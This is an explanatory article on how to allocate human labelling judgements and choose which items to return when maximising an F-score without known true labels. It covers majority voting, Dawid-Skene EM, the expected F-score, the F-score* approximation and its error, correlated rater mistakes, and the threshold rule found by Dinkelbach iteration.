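# Allocating human labelling effort to maximise a chosen metric when the true labels are unknown

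## The labelling problem and the measures used

In data labelling, people sort items into classes. The items may be photographs, product records, medical scans or messages to a chatbot. Organisations use the labels to train and test machine-learning systems, and sometimes to act on the items directly, for instance by removing harmful posts. Human judgement costs far more than computation, and people make mistakes, so whoever commissions the labels has to decide which items most need a person's attention.

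A requester, the person or organisation paying for the labels, has n items and can afford a limited number of judgements. Raters, the people who judge the items, sometimes answer wrongly. The requester wants the finished labels to score as high as possible on some metric, such as the share that are correct. Nobody knows the true labels while the work is going on, so the requester must choose which items to send out again using only the answers collected so far. *QASCA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2015) frames this as choosing which k of the n items to give a rater who has just become available.

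### Fixed and adaptive assignment

The simplest plan is to buy the same number of judgements for every item. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a requester sends each question to z raters and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting repeated answers and taking a vote as the most common way to ensure label quality.

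Suppose every rater has a 20% chance of getting a particular question wrong, independently of the others. The majority answer of three raters is then wrong 10.4% of the time, of five raters 5.8% and of seven raters 3.3%. Each extra pair of raters adds the same number of labels but removes less error than the pair before. On a misleading item, where a randomly chosen rater is wrong more often than right, Liao and colleagues prove that extra raters make the majority answer worse.

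Zheng and colleagues object to the fixed plan because it doesn't account for difficulty. An easy question may have a clear answer before all z raters have seen it, while a controversial one may need more than z. Liao and colleagues measured how much of the repetition is redundant, using logs from a professional platform whose workers had re-annotated two public image datasets (196,446 tasks in one, 16,000 in the other). They predicted which planned answers would end up in the minority and cancelled those in simulation. This removed over 35% of the repeats and left more than 99.9% of the majority-vote labels unchanged. The result is good evidence of redundancy but little evidence of the labels' accuracy, because the comparison was with the full majority vote, which counts a label as correct even when most raters were mistaken.

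The alternative is to decide each assignment as answers arrive. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure of this kind for medical screening. Two experts first judge each case. The program computes its confidence in the combined label from their answers and estimated reliability, and asks another expert only while that confidence is below a threshold. If two experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the confidence is about 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree, in which case the program asks a third expert. On three datasets, one of them artificial, the procedure needed up to 50% fewer expert answers than a non-adaptive baseline of comparable accuracy.

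Spreading judgements over many items can work better than concentrating them on a few. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional vote on an item improves a statistical forecast. On IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional dialogue, the first additional vote lowered the forecast's error (its negative log-likelihood) by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. Two other corpora showed a similar drop. In a simulation with fixed budgets, spreading the votes evenly over the items beat concentrating them on a smaller set in all 15 settings, significantly so in 14. The simulation aimed for broad coverage, and the paper limits the finding to its own corpora and protocol. A requester with a different aim could reasonably allocate the same budget differently, so the aim needs to be stated exactly.

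### Precision, recall and the F-score

Bary and colleagues aim to maximise accuracy, the share of items that end up with the correct label. Accuracy is a sensible aim when every class matters and none is very rare. Often, though, a requester is looking for a single target class whose members, the positives, are a tiny part of the collection. The share of positives in the collection is called the prevalence.

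If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a requester who labels every message harmless gets 9,900 right. This gives 99% accuracy without paying any raters, but it finds none of the harmful messages.

Two other measures expose the failure. Both concern the items that the requester returns, meaning the ones finally labelled positive.

- Precision is the share of returned items that are truly positive.
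- Recall is the share of true positives that the requester returns.

Either one is easy to maximise alone. Returning everything gives perfect recall, and returning a single very safe bet will usually give perfect precision. The F-score combines them into one number, their weighted harmonic mean:

F = 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 puts the emphasis on precision, a value below 0.5 on recall, and α = 0.5 gives the balanced version, F1. Substituting the definitions of precision and recall turns the formula into a ratio of counts, which is often easier to work with:

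F = (true positives returned) / (α × items returned + (1 − α) × positives in the collection)

Much of the literature uses a different parameter, β, where the user considers recall β times as important as precision. The conversion is α = 1/(1 + β²), and the score in terms of β is (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). So β = 1 is the same as α = 0.5, and β = 2, a common choice when misses are a serious problem, is the same as α = 0.2.

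Here are three ways of dealing with the 10,000 messages:

| What the requester returns | Harmful messages found | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 100 | 99% | 0 by convention | 0% | 0 |
| Everything | 100 of 100 | 1% | 1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| 200 messages, 80 of them harmful | 80 of 100 | 98.6% | 40% | 80% | 0.53 |

The requester who finds 80 harmful messages has lower accuracy than the one who finds none, but a higher F1. The middle row also shows why F1 uses the harmonic mean. An ordinary average of 1% precision and 100% recall would be about 50%, which is too high for a requester who did no sorting, while the harmonic mean is about 2%.

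Correcting a missed positive and correcting a false alarm can also change F1 by different amounts. *Utility Theory, Minimum Effort, and Predictive Coding* (Sebastiani, 2013) gives an example with 20 documents, in which a classifier has found 4 positives, missed 4 and raised 3 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53. Correcting one miss raises F1 to 0.63, whereas correcting one false alarm raises it only to 0.57. Either correction raises accuracy by 5 percentage points.

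Rater error also matters more for a rare class. Suppose a single rater judges each of the 10,000 messages and is wrong 5% of the time on both harmful and harmless ones. On average, the rater flags 95 of the 100 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones, so precision is 16%. Taking the majority vote of three raters on every message would raise precision to 58% and F1 to 0.73, but would require 30,000 judgements. If the requester instead sends only the 590 flagged messages to two more raters and takes the majority vote, the process takes 11,180 judgements and F1 is 0.78. Precision rises to 66%, but recall is 95% rather than 99% because the five harmful messages that the first rater missed are not rechecked. These figures assume that raters err independently. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same confusing items, which makes repeated judgements less useful.

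Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, criticise the F-score for ignoring true negatives, the items correctly left out. This matters little when searching for harmful messages, because the number of innocuous ones correctly ignored is of little interest. It is a real fault in cancer screening, where healthy patients also have a stake in a correct result. They also argue that precision and recall each estimate a specific probability but their harmonic mean does not, and that other means would have worked about as well. The F-score also depends on prevalence. Returning every item gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are positive, 0.33 when a fifth are, and 0.02 in the example above, so comparing F-scores across collections with different prevalence is risky.

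Christen and colleagues' most practical criticism is that very different results can have the same F-score. In one of their examples, with 300 positives among 1,000 items, one classifier has precision of 0.942 and recall of 0.650, another has 0.654 and 0.933, and both have an F1 of 0.769. The first misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms, while the second misses 20 and raises 148. Anyone dealing with harmful content would prefer one to the other. A requester expresses that preference by choosing α. At α = 0.25 the scores become 0.70 and 0.84, and at α = 0.75 they become 0.85 and 0.71. They advise reporting precision and recall alongside any F-score, which seems the least a requester should ask for.

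### What the judgements are for

A requester might want human judgements for at least three purposes, and judging an item may be valuable for one purpose but nearly useless for another.

The main subject here is labelling a given set of items, for which the requester wants the best possible final labels. Zheng and colleagues work on this problem. Sebastiani does too, starting from documents that a classifier has already labelled and asking which ones a person should inspect and correct.

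When the goal is instead to train a classifier, the labelled items are examples from which it learns to judge other items. Choosing those examples so that it learns from few of them is called active learning. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, explain why the choice matters for rare classes. If 1 text in 1,000 is positive and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample has about a 61% chance of containing no positives. They proposed uncertainty sampling, in which a person labels the items whose estimated probability of being positive is closest to 0.5, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. They compared it with relevance sampling, in which the person labels the items most likely to be positive.

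Lewis and Gale's test used news headlines in ten categories, each covering less than 0.5% of the headlines. Every run began with three positive examples and continued to 999 labels. For headlines about Burma, the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling reached an average F1 of 0.65 on new headlines, against 0.20 for relevance sampling. A classifier trained on all 319,463 labelled headlines reached only 0.46, though they suspected that their training method used the large set poorly. The labels came from existing keywords, so the experiment involved no rater error.

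That is strong evidence about training a classifier but very little evidence about labelling a set. Lewis and Gale themselves call relevance sampling reasonable when the user cares more about seeing relevant texts than about getting a good classifier. Sebastiani similarly claims that a ranking designed for active learning is suboptimal for correcting the labels of the documents at hand. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026), which studies interactive search for rare image categories with 10 labels per round, scores the two goals separately. It uses F1 on held-out items to assess the classifier, but draws its main conclusions from a measure of whether the search has found positives and a varied range of them.

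The remaining purpose is to measure a system, where the requester wants an accurate estimate of a quantity such as how often a model's answers are acceptable, and may not care about any individual item's label. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), the requester has a cheap, error-prone rating and an expensive, trusted one, and sets each item's probability of getting the expensive rating. Buying fewer expensive ratings leaves money to cover more items, but skipping them where the cheap rating is inaccurate makes the estimate noisier. If the cheap rating is inaccurate enough, the best policy is to buy the expensive one every time.

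These purposes can conflict within one project. Uncertainty sampling produces an unrepresentative set of labels by design, and Lewis and Gale warned that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from such a sample would need new methods.

### Six items

A small case makes the labelling problem concrete. A requester has six messages, and raters have already given some answers on each. From those answers the requester has worked out a posterior probability for every message, which is the probability that it is harmful in light of the answers received so far:

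0.9, 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05

We assume the probabilities are calibrated, so about 35% of all messages with a probability of 0.35 are harmful. On average, 2.2 of the six messages are then harmful, but nobody knows which ones.

To maximise accuracy, the requester should return every message that is more likely harmful than not, here the messages at 0.9 and 0.6. The best choice for F1 is less clear. Returning only the message at 0.9 keeps precision high but misses 1.3 harmful messages on average, while returning all six brings in an average of 3.8 false alarms. The message at 0.35 is hard to decide on because it is probably harmless but still has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

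Now suppose the requester has money for one more judgement. They would spend it on the message at 0.6 under uncertainty sampling, or on the message at 0.9 under relevance sampling. Neither rule uses the F-score, so another judgement on a different one of the six messages might raise the F-score of the final list more.

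## Estimating the F-score without the true labels

The six messages came with posterior probabilities. In practice, a requester starts with raw answers. For example, two raters might call a message harmful and a third call it harmless. The requester has to turn these answers into probabilities before estimating any metric.

### From answers to posterior probabilities

The conversion uses Bayes' rule. For one message,

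P(harmful | answers) = P(harmful) × P(answers | harmful) / P(answers)

P(harmful) is the prior, the probability that the message is harmful before anyone has judged it, and is usually set to the estimated prevalence. P(answers | harmful) is the chance that these raters would give these answers to a harmful message. If raters err independently given the true label, this is the product of each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave. The requester does the same calculation for "harmless" and scales the two results to add up to 1.

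Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages. They answer "harmful" four times as often for a harmful message as for a harmless one, so each such answer multiplies the odds of harm by 4. In the medical screening example, two experts of this quality who agreed gave a confidence of 94%, but only because the calculation began at even odds. If 10% of messages are harmful, two "harmful" answers raise the probability of harm to 64%. If 1% are harmful, two such answers raise it to 14%, and a third raises it to only 39%.

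The requester rarely knows the prevalence either. Zheng and colleagues estimate it by averaging the current posteriors, and they update the estimate as answers arrive. With two labels, their program starts every item at a probability of 50%, which is far too high for a rare class, so the earliest posteriors are unreliable when the class is rare.

The posteriors also depend on how the requester describes a rater. The simplest description is a single accuracy, the rater's chance of being right on any item. A confusion matrix is more detailed and lists the rater's chance of giving each possible answer for each true label.

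The difference can be large for a rare class. Suppose a rater flags 60% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. At 1% prevalence, this rater is right 98.6% of the time, but almost all of the correct answers are on harmless messages. A requester who used that single figure would divide the odds of harm by 71 whenever the rater answered "harmless". The correct divisor is about 2.5, because the rater misses 40% of the harmful messages.

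Zheng and colleagues compared the confusion matrix with the single accuracy using answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In entity resolution, where raters decide whether two product descriptions refer to the same product, F1 was 82.02% with the confusion matrix and 72.80% with the single accuracy. They explain that the two kinds of error have different rates because a rater can reject a match after spotting one difference, but has to check every feature to confirm one. The matrix also did better at sorting tweets into positive, neutral and negative (87.09% accuracy against 78.64%), since raters confuse positive with neutral more often than with negative. Both scored 93.33% on film posters, where raters judged which of two films came out first, and the single accuracy did slightly better at picking out positive tweets.

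For both methods, however, they calculated the priors from the true labels, and the rater models from the true labels of a random 80% of each rater's answers. The comparison therefore shows which model describes raters better when their error rates are known, but very little about how well a requester could estimate those rates. A rater who has judged 200 messages at 1% prevalence has seen about two harmful ones, which is hardly enough to estimate what fraction they miss.

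### Estimating raters and labels together

The requester needs the raters' error rates to infer the labels, and the labels to measure the error rates. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both at once for errors in patient records. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation of a program for combining raters' answers, describes as follows:

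- The E-step estimates the probability of each true label from the answers, the priors and the current error rates.
- The M-step re-estimates each rater's error rates from the answers and those label probabilities.

The program repeats the steps until the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, their model extends fairly easily to raters who have each judged only some of the items, as is normal in paid labelling.

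An example shows how EM handles disagreement. Raters A, B and C judge 20 messages. All three agree on 12 of them, C alone disagrees on 5, B on 2 and A on 1. For simplicity, we assume that each rater is equally accurate on both labels and that the two labels are equally likely beforehand. If we provisionally treat the majority answers as correct, A is 95% accurate, B 90% and C 75%.

On the message where A disagreed with B and C, those accuracies give the majority answer a 59% chance of being right. The M-step therefore counts A's answer as 59% of an error rather than a whole one, and adjusts the counts for B and C too. The majority's chance drops to 51% in the second round and 47% in the third, when the program switches to A's answer. A's extra weight comes entirely from agreeing with the others on other messages, without any true labels.

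This makes EM's starting point important. The raters' answers would fit equally well if every label were the opposite and every rater were mostly wrong. Starting from the majority vote steers EM away from that solution only if most raters are better than chance.

The evidence that EM helps in practice is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the estimated confusion matrices moved closer to the real ones as raters completed more work. But *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices had lower mean accuracy across datasets than majority voting. It argues that requesters usually buy five or more labels per item from raters they have already screened, and that majority voting is hard to beat under those conditions. This result is for accuracy and may not hold for the F-score when a class is rare, but it is a good reason to check an elaborate rater model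 against majority voting.

Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2014), in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that even very inaccurate estimates of rater quality were useful for deciding who should judge which item. Choosing the most probable label was much more sensitive to errors in those estimates, and its performance fell quickly as they got worse. Estimating an F-score also relies on the posteriors, so it is probably somewhat sensitive to these errors too.

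### The expected F-score

The rest would be easy if the metric were accuracy. Expected accuracy is the average probability that an item's chosen label is correct, and each item's contribution to that average doesn't depend on the other items.

The F-score doesn't split up like this, because its denominator includes the number of positives in the whole collection. Take two messages with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.35, and suppose the requester returns only the first. If the first is harmful and the second harmless, which has a probability of 0.585, F1 is 1. If both are harmful, which has a probability of 0.315, F1 is 0.67. Otherwise it is 0. The expected F-score is the average over all the possible true labellings, each weighted by its probability:

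0.585 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.67 = 0.795

So the credit for correctly returning the first message depends on the true label of a message that the requester left out.

Listing every possible labelling soon becomes impossible as the collection grows, since 1,000 items have about 10^301 of them. Jansche (2007), in *A Maximum Expected Utility Framework for Binary Sequence Labeling*, avoids listing them because, for a fixed list of returned items, the F-score depends only on the number of true positives returned and the number of positives in the whole collection. For 1,000 items, there are at most 501,501 possible pairs of these counts.

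The algorithm goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table with the probability of each pair of total positives and true positives. A negative item changes neither count, while a positive item adds one to the total, and to the true positives if the requester returned it. After the last item, the algorithm multiplies each pair's F-score by its probability and sums the results. The running time grows with the cube of the number of items when evaluating one list, and with the fourth power when finding the best list. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) later cut the search for the best list to quadratic time for the usual values of β, which reduced the running time for collections of tens of thousands of items from hours to seconds.

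Returning the top two of the six messages gives an expected F1 of about 0.705, computed exactly. The actual F1 can differ widely from this average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The list has a 24% chance of being perfect and a 4% chance of containing no harmful messages.

The exact method needs a value for the F-score when there are no positives and the requester returns nothing, because the formula then becomes 0/0. Jansche sets it to 1, while other conventions set it to 0. For ten messages that each have a 1% chance of being harmful, returning nothing has an expected F1 of 0.90 under the first convention and 0 under the second. A requester with a very rare class needs to find out which convention their software uses.

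The method also assumes that the items' true labels are independent of each other given the answers. This would fail if, for example, one person had sent many near-identical messages. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the assumption can badly hurt performance in the worst case, but that methods relying on it did at least as well as the alternatives on the practical datasets tested.

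### F-score* and the size of its error

Zheng and colleagues needed something faster than the cubic method, because their system has to evaluate the metric repeatedly while a rater waits. Their approximation, F-score*, divides the expected numerator of the F-score by its expected denominator:

F-score* = (sum of posteriors of returned items) / (α × items returned + (1 − α) × sum of all posteriors)

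For the top two of the six messages, the numerator is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The posteriors of all six add up to 2.2, so the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 2.1, and F-score* is 0.714. This differs from the exact figure of 0.705 because dividing the average numerator by the average denominator does not generally give the average of the ratio.

Zheng and colleagues state that the error is of order 1/n, where n is the number of items, so doubling n roughly halves it. They checked this on simulated posteriors and randomly chosen lists, averaging over 1,000 trials. The error was below 0.5 percentage points at 20 items, averaged 0.19 points at 50 items with α = 0.5, and was at most 0.01 points at 1,000 items. It was zero when α = 1, because the F-score is then precision, whose denominator is the number of items returned and isn't random.

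But the simulation drew each posterior uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the items were positive, and a collection of 1,000 had about 500 positives. Collection size and the number of positives rose together, so the results can't separate their effects. A real collection of 1,000 items at 1% prevalence has 10 positives, about as many as the simulated collection of 20.

A standard formula from statistics, which *Graphon Mixtures* (2025) states for ratios in general, gives the leading part of the error. If X is the numerator and Y the denominator,

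E(X/Y) ≈ E(X)/E(Y) − Cov(X, Y)/E(Y)² + E(X) × Var(Y)/E(Y)³

The first term is F-score*, and the other two approximate its error. The number of items doesn't appear in these error terms. An item with posterior p adds p to the expected number of positives and p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of positives, so the variance is never more than the expected number. The expected denominator is at least (1 − α) times the expected number of positives. For a fixed α below 1, the error terms therefore shrink at least as fast as 1 divided by the expected number of positives. For Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the formula gives errors of about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.01 points at 20, 50 and 1,000 items, which agrees well with their results.

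An extreme case shows this without any approximation. If we add a million messages with a posterior of exactly 0 to the six, F-score* stays at 0.714 and the exact value at 0.705, even though n is much larger.

For a less artificial test, suppose a requester returns only the items confirmed with certainty to be positive. The requester expects to have missed an equal number among the remaining items, each of which has the same small probability of being positive. F-score* is then 0.667 whatever the size of the collection, and the exact value is easy to calculate.

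| Items | Expected positives | F-score* | Exact expected F1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6667 | 0.7353 | 0.0686 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.6667 | 0.7358 | 0.0691 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.6667 | 0.6741 | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.6667 | 0.6674 | 0.0007 |

Having a hundred times as many items makes no useful difference to the error if the expected number of positives stays at 2. Having ten times as many positives cuts the error to about a tenth. So the 1/n rule is correct when prevalence stays fixed as the collection grows, but it is a misleading guide to how large a collection must be when positives are rare.

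F-score* is too low in this test and too high for the six messages, so a requester can't treat it as a cautious estimate. The correction formula doesn't fix this for tiny collections, since it accounts for just under a third of the gap in the six-message case. The exact calculation is better when only a handful of positives are expected. Once a few dozen are expected, error from the approximation will usually matter less than error in the posteriors it uses.

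### One collection or a whole population

Ye and colleagues distinguish the expected F-score from the population F-score, which is easy to confuse with it because people also call it the F-score of a method. The expected F-score is defined for a particular finite set of items and a particular list of returned ones. The population F-score is defined for a rule, such as "return every message above 0.4", applied to an endless supply of items from the same source. It is calculated from the long-run rates of true positives, false alarms and misses, so it does not average over possible labellings.

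F-score* has the same form as the population version. If a requester had a million copies of the six messages, with the true label of each copy drawn independently, and returned every copy of the top two, the expected F1 would be almost exactly 0.714. With only one copy of each message, the expected F1 falls to 0.705.

Ye and colleagues prove that a rule's score on a random sample approaches its population score as the sample grows, and that their guarantee weakens as prevalence falls. For F1 at 95% confidence, their bound applies only to samples of at least 154 items if half are positive, or about 383,000 if 1% are. These are worst-case figures, and the sample score will usually converge much sooner. *Statistical Formulas for F Measures* (2020) also derives a bound on the sampling variance of F-scores, which grows as positive and returned items both become rarer.

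The distinction matters in practice when the set is small. Ye and colleagues generated artificial data with 5% positives and gave two methods the true probabilities. The first method chose the list with the highest expected F-score for the set at hand, and the second applied the best fixed cut-off for the population. On sets of 100 items, the first method's F1 was 2.6 points higher on average over 2,000 trials. On a set of 3,000, it was only half a point higher.

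That advantage depends on good probabilities. When Ye and colleagues used a model that could not represent the imbalance between the classes, maximising the expected F-score gave an F1 of 75% on the set of 3,000, while a cut-off tuned on training data reached 92%. The model's probabilities were wrong, but it still ranked the items well, which is all that a tuned cut-off needs. They also found that F1 was more sensitive to errors in the model when positives were rare. A requester without true labels cannot tune a cut-off, so the calibration of the posteriors matters a great deal.

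### When raters share a mistake

The most doubtful step in computing the posteriors is multiplying together the probabilities of the raters' answers. This is correct only if the raters' mistakes are independent given the true label, and they aren't when the raters have read the same ambiguous instructions.

Suppose 10% of messages are harmful, and raters are right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless messages. If they err independently, two "harmful" answers give a posterior of 64%, as before. Now suppose that half of the false alarms have a shared cause: one harmless message in ten is a dark joke, and every rater mistakes dark jokes for threats. Raters err independently on the other harmless messages, just often enough to keep each rater's accuracy on all harmless messages at 80%. Two raters now both flag 11% of the harmless messages, compared with 4% if all their errors were independent,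 so the correct posterior after two "harmful" answers is 39%.

Adding more raters makes the error larger. If five raters all answer "harmful", the usual calculation gives a 99% probability that the message is harmful, while the correct probability is 27%. A truly harmful message gets five "harmful" answers only a third of the time, because each rater misses one in five, whereas a dark joke gets them every time. A requester who returned 100 such messages would expect about one false alarm and get about 73. Both the exact expected F-score and F-score* would be far too high, and nothing in either calculation would reveal the error.

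EM doesn't reliably detect this, because it estimates raters' accuracy from how well their answers agree. Torrance (1994) studied the problem in medical testing, where researchers use similar models to assess several tests without a definitive diagnosis. When some observers made dependent errors, the models underestimated those observers' error rates and overestimated the error rates of any independent observers. They also usually overestimated the true prevalence when it was below 50%. Torrance considered the methods most dangerous when prevalence is low and false positives are common. These conditions are common in screening, and a search for harmful messages looks very similar.

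One fix is to model each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability, so that agreement on a hard item counts for less. If raters are right only 55% of the time on a particular message, two "harmful" answers at 10% prevalence give a posterior probability of harm of 14% instead of 64%. This handles errors that cluster because some items are hard for everyone. In the usual form of the model, however, difficulty moves a competent rater's accuracy towards chance but never below it, so the model doesn't account for the dark jokes, which raters confidently and consistently mislabel.

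Another fix is to model the correlation directly, for example by assuming that raters with the same training share some errors, so that their agreement counts for less than agreement between independent raters. This requires more raters than the basic model does, or outside information about who is likely to err together. Three raters answering yes or no to every item can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The basic model uses all seven to estimate the prevalence and two error rates for each rater, so none are left to estimate a correlation.

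Even then, if every rater wrongly believes that dark jokes are harmful, their answers will be the same as if the jokes really were harmful, so no model can distinguish the two cases from the answers alone. The requester needs a trusted labeller who doesn't share the mistake to label a sample of the messages, including some on which the ordinary raters were unanimous.

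## The threshold rule for returning items as positive

To maximise accuracy, a requester returns every item whose posterior probability of being positive is above 0.5.

The F-score needs a different cut-off. Among lists of the same length, the denominator of F-score* is always the same, so the best list of any given length consists of the items with the highest posteriors. For the six messages, that leaves six lists to compare:

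| Messages returned | F-score* (α = 0.5) | Exact expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.563 | 0.587 |
| Top 2 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| Top 3 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Top 4 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| Top 5 | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| All 6 | 0.537 | 0.518 |

Returning the top two messages is best by either measure, but under F-score* it beats returning the top three by less than 0.003, so the message at 0.35 is only narrowly excluded.

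### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a list has an F-score* of N/D. Returning one more item with posterior p adds p to the numerator and α to the denominator. The new score, (N + p)/(D + α), is higher than the old one exactly when p/α is higher than N/D, that is, when the item's posterior is more than α times the current score.

This argument changes one item at a time. Zheng and colleagues prove the rule for all lists at once. Let λ* be the highest F-score* that any list can reach. Then for every list,

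sum of returned posteriors ≤ λ* × (α × items returned + (1 − α) × sum of all posteriors)

Moving the term for the returned items to the left gives

sum over returned items of (p − αλ*) ≤ λ* × (1 − α) × sum of all posteriors

The right-hand side is the same for every list, and the two sides are equal for the best list, so the best list maximises the left-hand side. To build it, the requester includes every item whose p − αλ* is positive and leaves out every item whose p − αλ* is negative. This gives the threshold rule, which returns an item when its posterior is at least αλ*. Including or leaving out an item exactly at the cut-off does not change the score.

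For F1, where α = 0.5, the cut-off is half the best attainable score. For the six messages, the cut-off is 0.357, so the message at 0.6 passes and the one at 0.35 fails. At α = 0.25, which favours recall, the cut-off drops to 0.193 and the requester returns four messages. At α = 0.75, it rises to 0.549 and the requester returns two.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, reached the same rule for F1 by comparing a classifier's F1 with and without a small group of equally scored items returned as positive. Including the group helps when its odds of being positive are at least the Jaccard index of the best classifier, which is true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false alarms and misses. The scores don't need to be probabilities, provided the requester knows how often positives and negatives receive each score. If they are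 calibrated probabilities, the threshold is half the optimal F1. Returning the top two of the six messages gives, on average, 1.5 true positives, 0.5 false alarms and 0.7 misses, so the Jaccard index is 0.556. Odds of 0.556 correspond to a probability of 0.357, as before.

The rule is exact for F-score* but only approximate for the expected F1 of a small set. If the third message's posterior rose from 0.35, the threshold rule would return it at 0.357, but the exact calculation would leave it out until 0.389. Between those two values, following the rule lowers expected F1 by at most 0.013. Ye and colleagues prove that such losses vanish as a random set grows, so on a large set the best fixed cut-off on the true probabilities does almost as well as the list with the highest expected F-score.

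### Finding the best score

The rule looks circular, because the requester needs λ* to choose the list and the list to calculate λ*. Zheng and colleagues solve this with a method for maximising ratios that W. Dinkelbach published in 1967:

1. Start with a guess for λ, such as 0.
2. Return every item whose posterior is at least αλ.
3. Calculate the F-score* of that list and use it as the new λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until λ stops changing.

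On the six messages, with α = 0.5, the method takes four rounds:

| Round | λ | Cut-off | Messages returned | F-score* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | All six | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.537 | 0.268 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 | 0.712 |
| 3 | 0.712 | 0.356 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.357 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.714 |

The score can't fall from one round to the next. Step 2 picks the list with the largest total of p − αλ, so its total is at least that of the previous list, which scored λ. By the algebra in the proof, the new list also scores at least λ. If it scores exactly λ, no list scores higher, so λ is the maximum.

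Each round takes time proportional to the number of items. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the method generally finished within 15 rounds on 2,000 items and took less than 0.05 seconds on 10,000. This speed matters more when a rater is waiting for work than in a one-off decision, where a requester could just as well sort the items and try every list length.

### How other items change the decision

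The decision on each item depends on the whole set, because λ* does. Zheng and colleagues show this with two pairs of items, using F1. In the first pair, the posteriors are 0.35 and 0.55. Returning only the item above 0.5 gives an expected F1 of 48.58%, and returning both gives 53.58%. The best F-score* is 0.62, so the cut-off is 0.31 and both items pass. In the second pair, the posteriors are 0.35 and 0.9. The best F-score* is 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.4, so the requester should leave out the item at 0.35, even though an item with the same posterior passed in the first pair.

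Items that nobody would return can have the same effect. Suppose the requester adds 100 messages, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, to the original six. Together the added messages contain one harmful message on average, which the requester has no good way to find. The best attainable score falls from 0.714 to 0.597, the cut-off falls to 0.298, and the message at 0.35 becomes worth returning. A requester who processes a collection in batches will therefore treat identical messages differently depending on the batch. To avoid this, they can compute a single cut-off for the whole collection.

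If a miss is always r times as bad as a false alarm, the requester minimises the expected loss by returning every item with a posterior of at least 1/(1 + r). They can calculate this threshold before seeing any items, and labelling does not change it.

The F-score rule also implies a cost ratio, but the ratio depends on the best achievable score, λ*. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that maximising the F-score is equivalent to minimising the total cost of errors, for costs that are unknown in advance. Its procedure trains classifiers with a range of costs and keeps the one with the best F-score. For F1, the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm is (2 − λ*)/λ*. The ratio is 1.2 when the best score is 0.9, 1.8 for the six messages, and 9 when the best score is 0.2. Maximising F1 therefore means accepting more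 false alarms to avoid a miss when the information about the items is worse.

The F-score rule is hard to justify as a description of harm, because a missed threat does the same damage however well the requester has sorted the other messages. A requester who can say how bad each error is should probably use a fixed cut-off, and can set a lower one for more severe harms. The F-score rule makes more sense when people can't agree on how bad the errors are, or when others will judge the labels by their F-score.

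### How much the rule gains

The threshold rule uses answers that the requester has already paid for, so any gain over a 0.5 cut-off costs nothing extra. Zheng and colleagues first measured the gain on 2,000 simulated posteriors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It exceeded 10 percentage points for about a quarter of the values of α, but was close to zero around α = 0.65. They explain this by showing that, for evenly spread posteriors, αλ* equals 0.5 when α is two-thirds, so the two rules return the same list.

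They then tested the rule on real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, scoring the lists against the true labels. Raters matched 2,000 pairs of product descriptions and judged tweets about Apple, 1,000 for positive sentiment and 1,000 for negative. Five systems for assigning work collected separate sets of answers. The baseline chose items at random, CDAS stopped asking about items whose labels already seemed certain, and AskIt! chose the most uncertain items. MaxMargin chose the items with the largest expected improvement, and ExpLoss used the expected loss from a wrong label. The gains in F-score from replacing the 0.5 cut-off, in percentage points, were:

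| Task | Baseline | CDAS | AskIt! | MaxMargin | ExpLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products (α = 0.5) | 2.59 | 2.69 | 4.56 | 5.49 | 4.32 |
| Positive tweets (α = 0.75) | 4.14 | 2.96 | 1.26 | 2.08 | 1.66 |
| Negative tweets (α = 0.25) | 14.12 | 10.45 | 12.44 | 14.26 | 9.98 |

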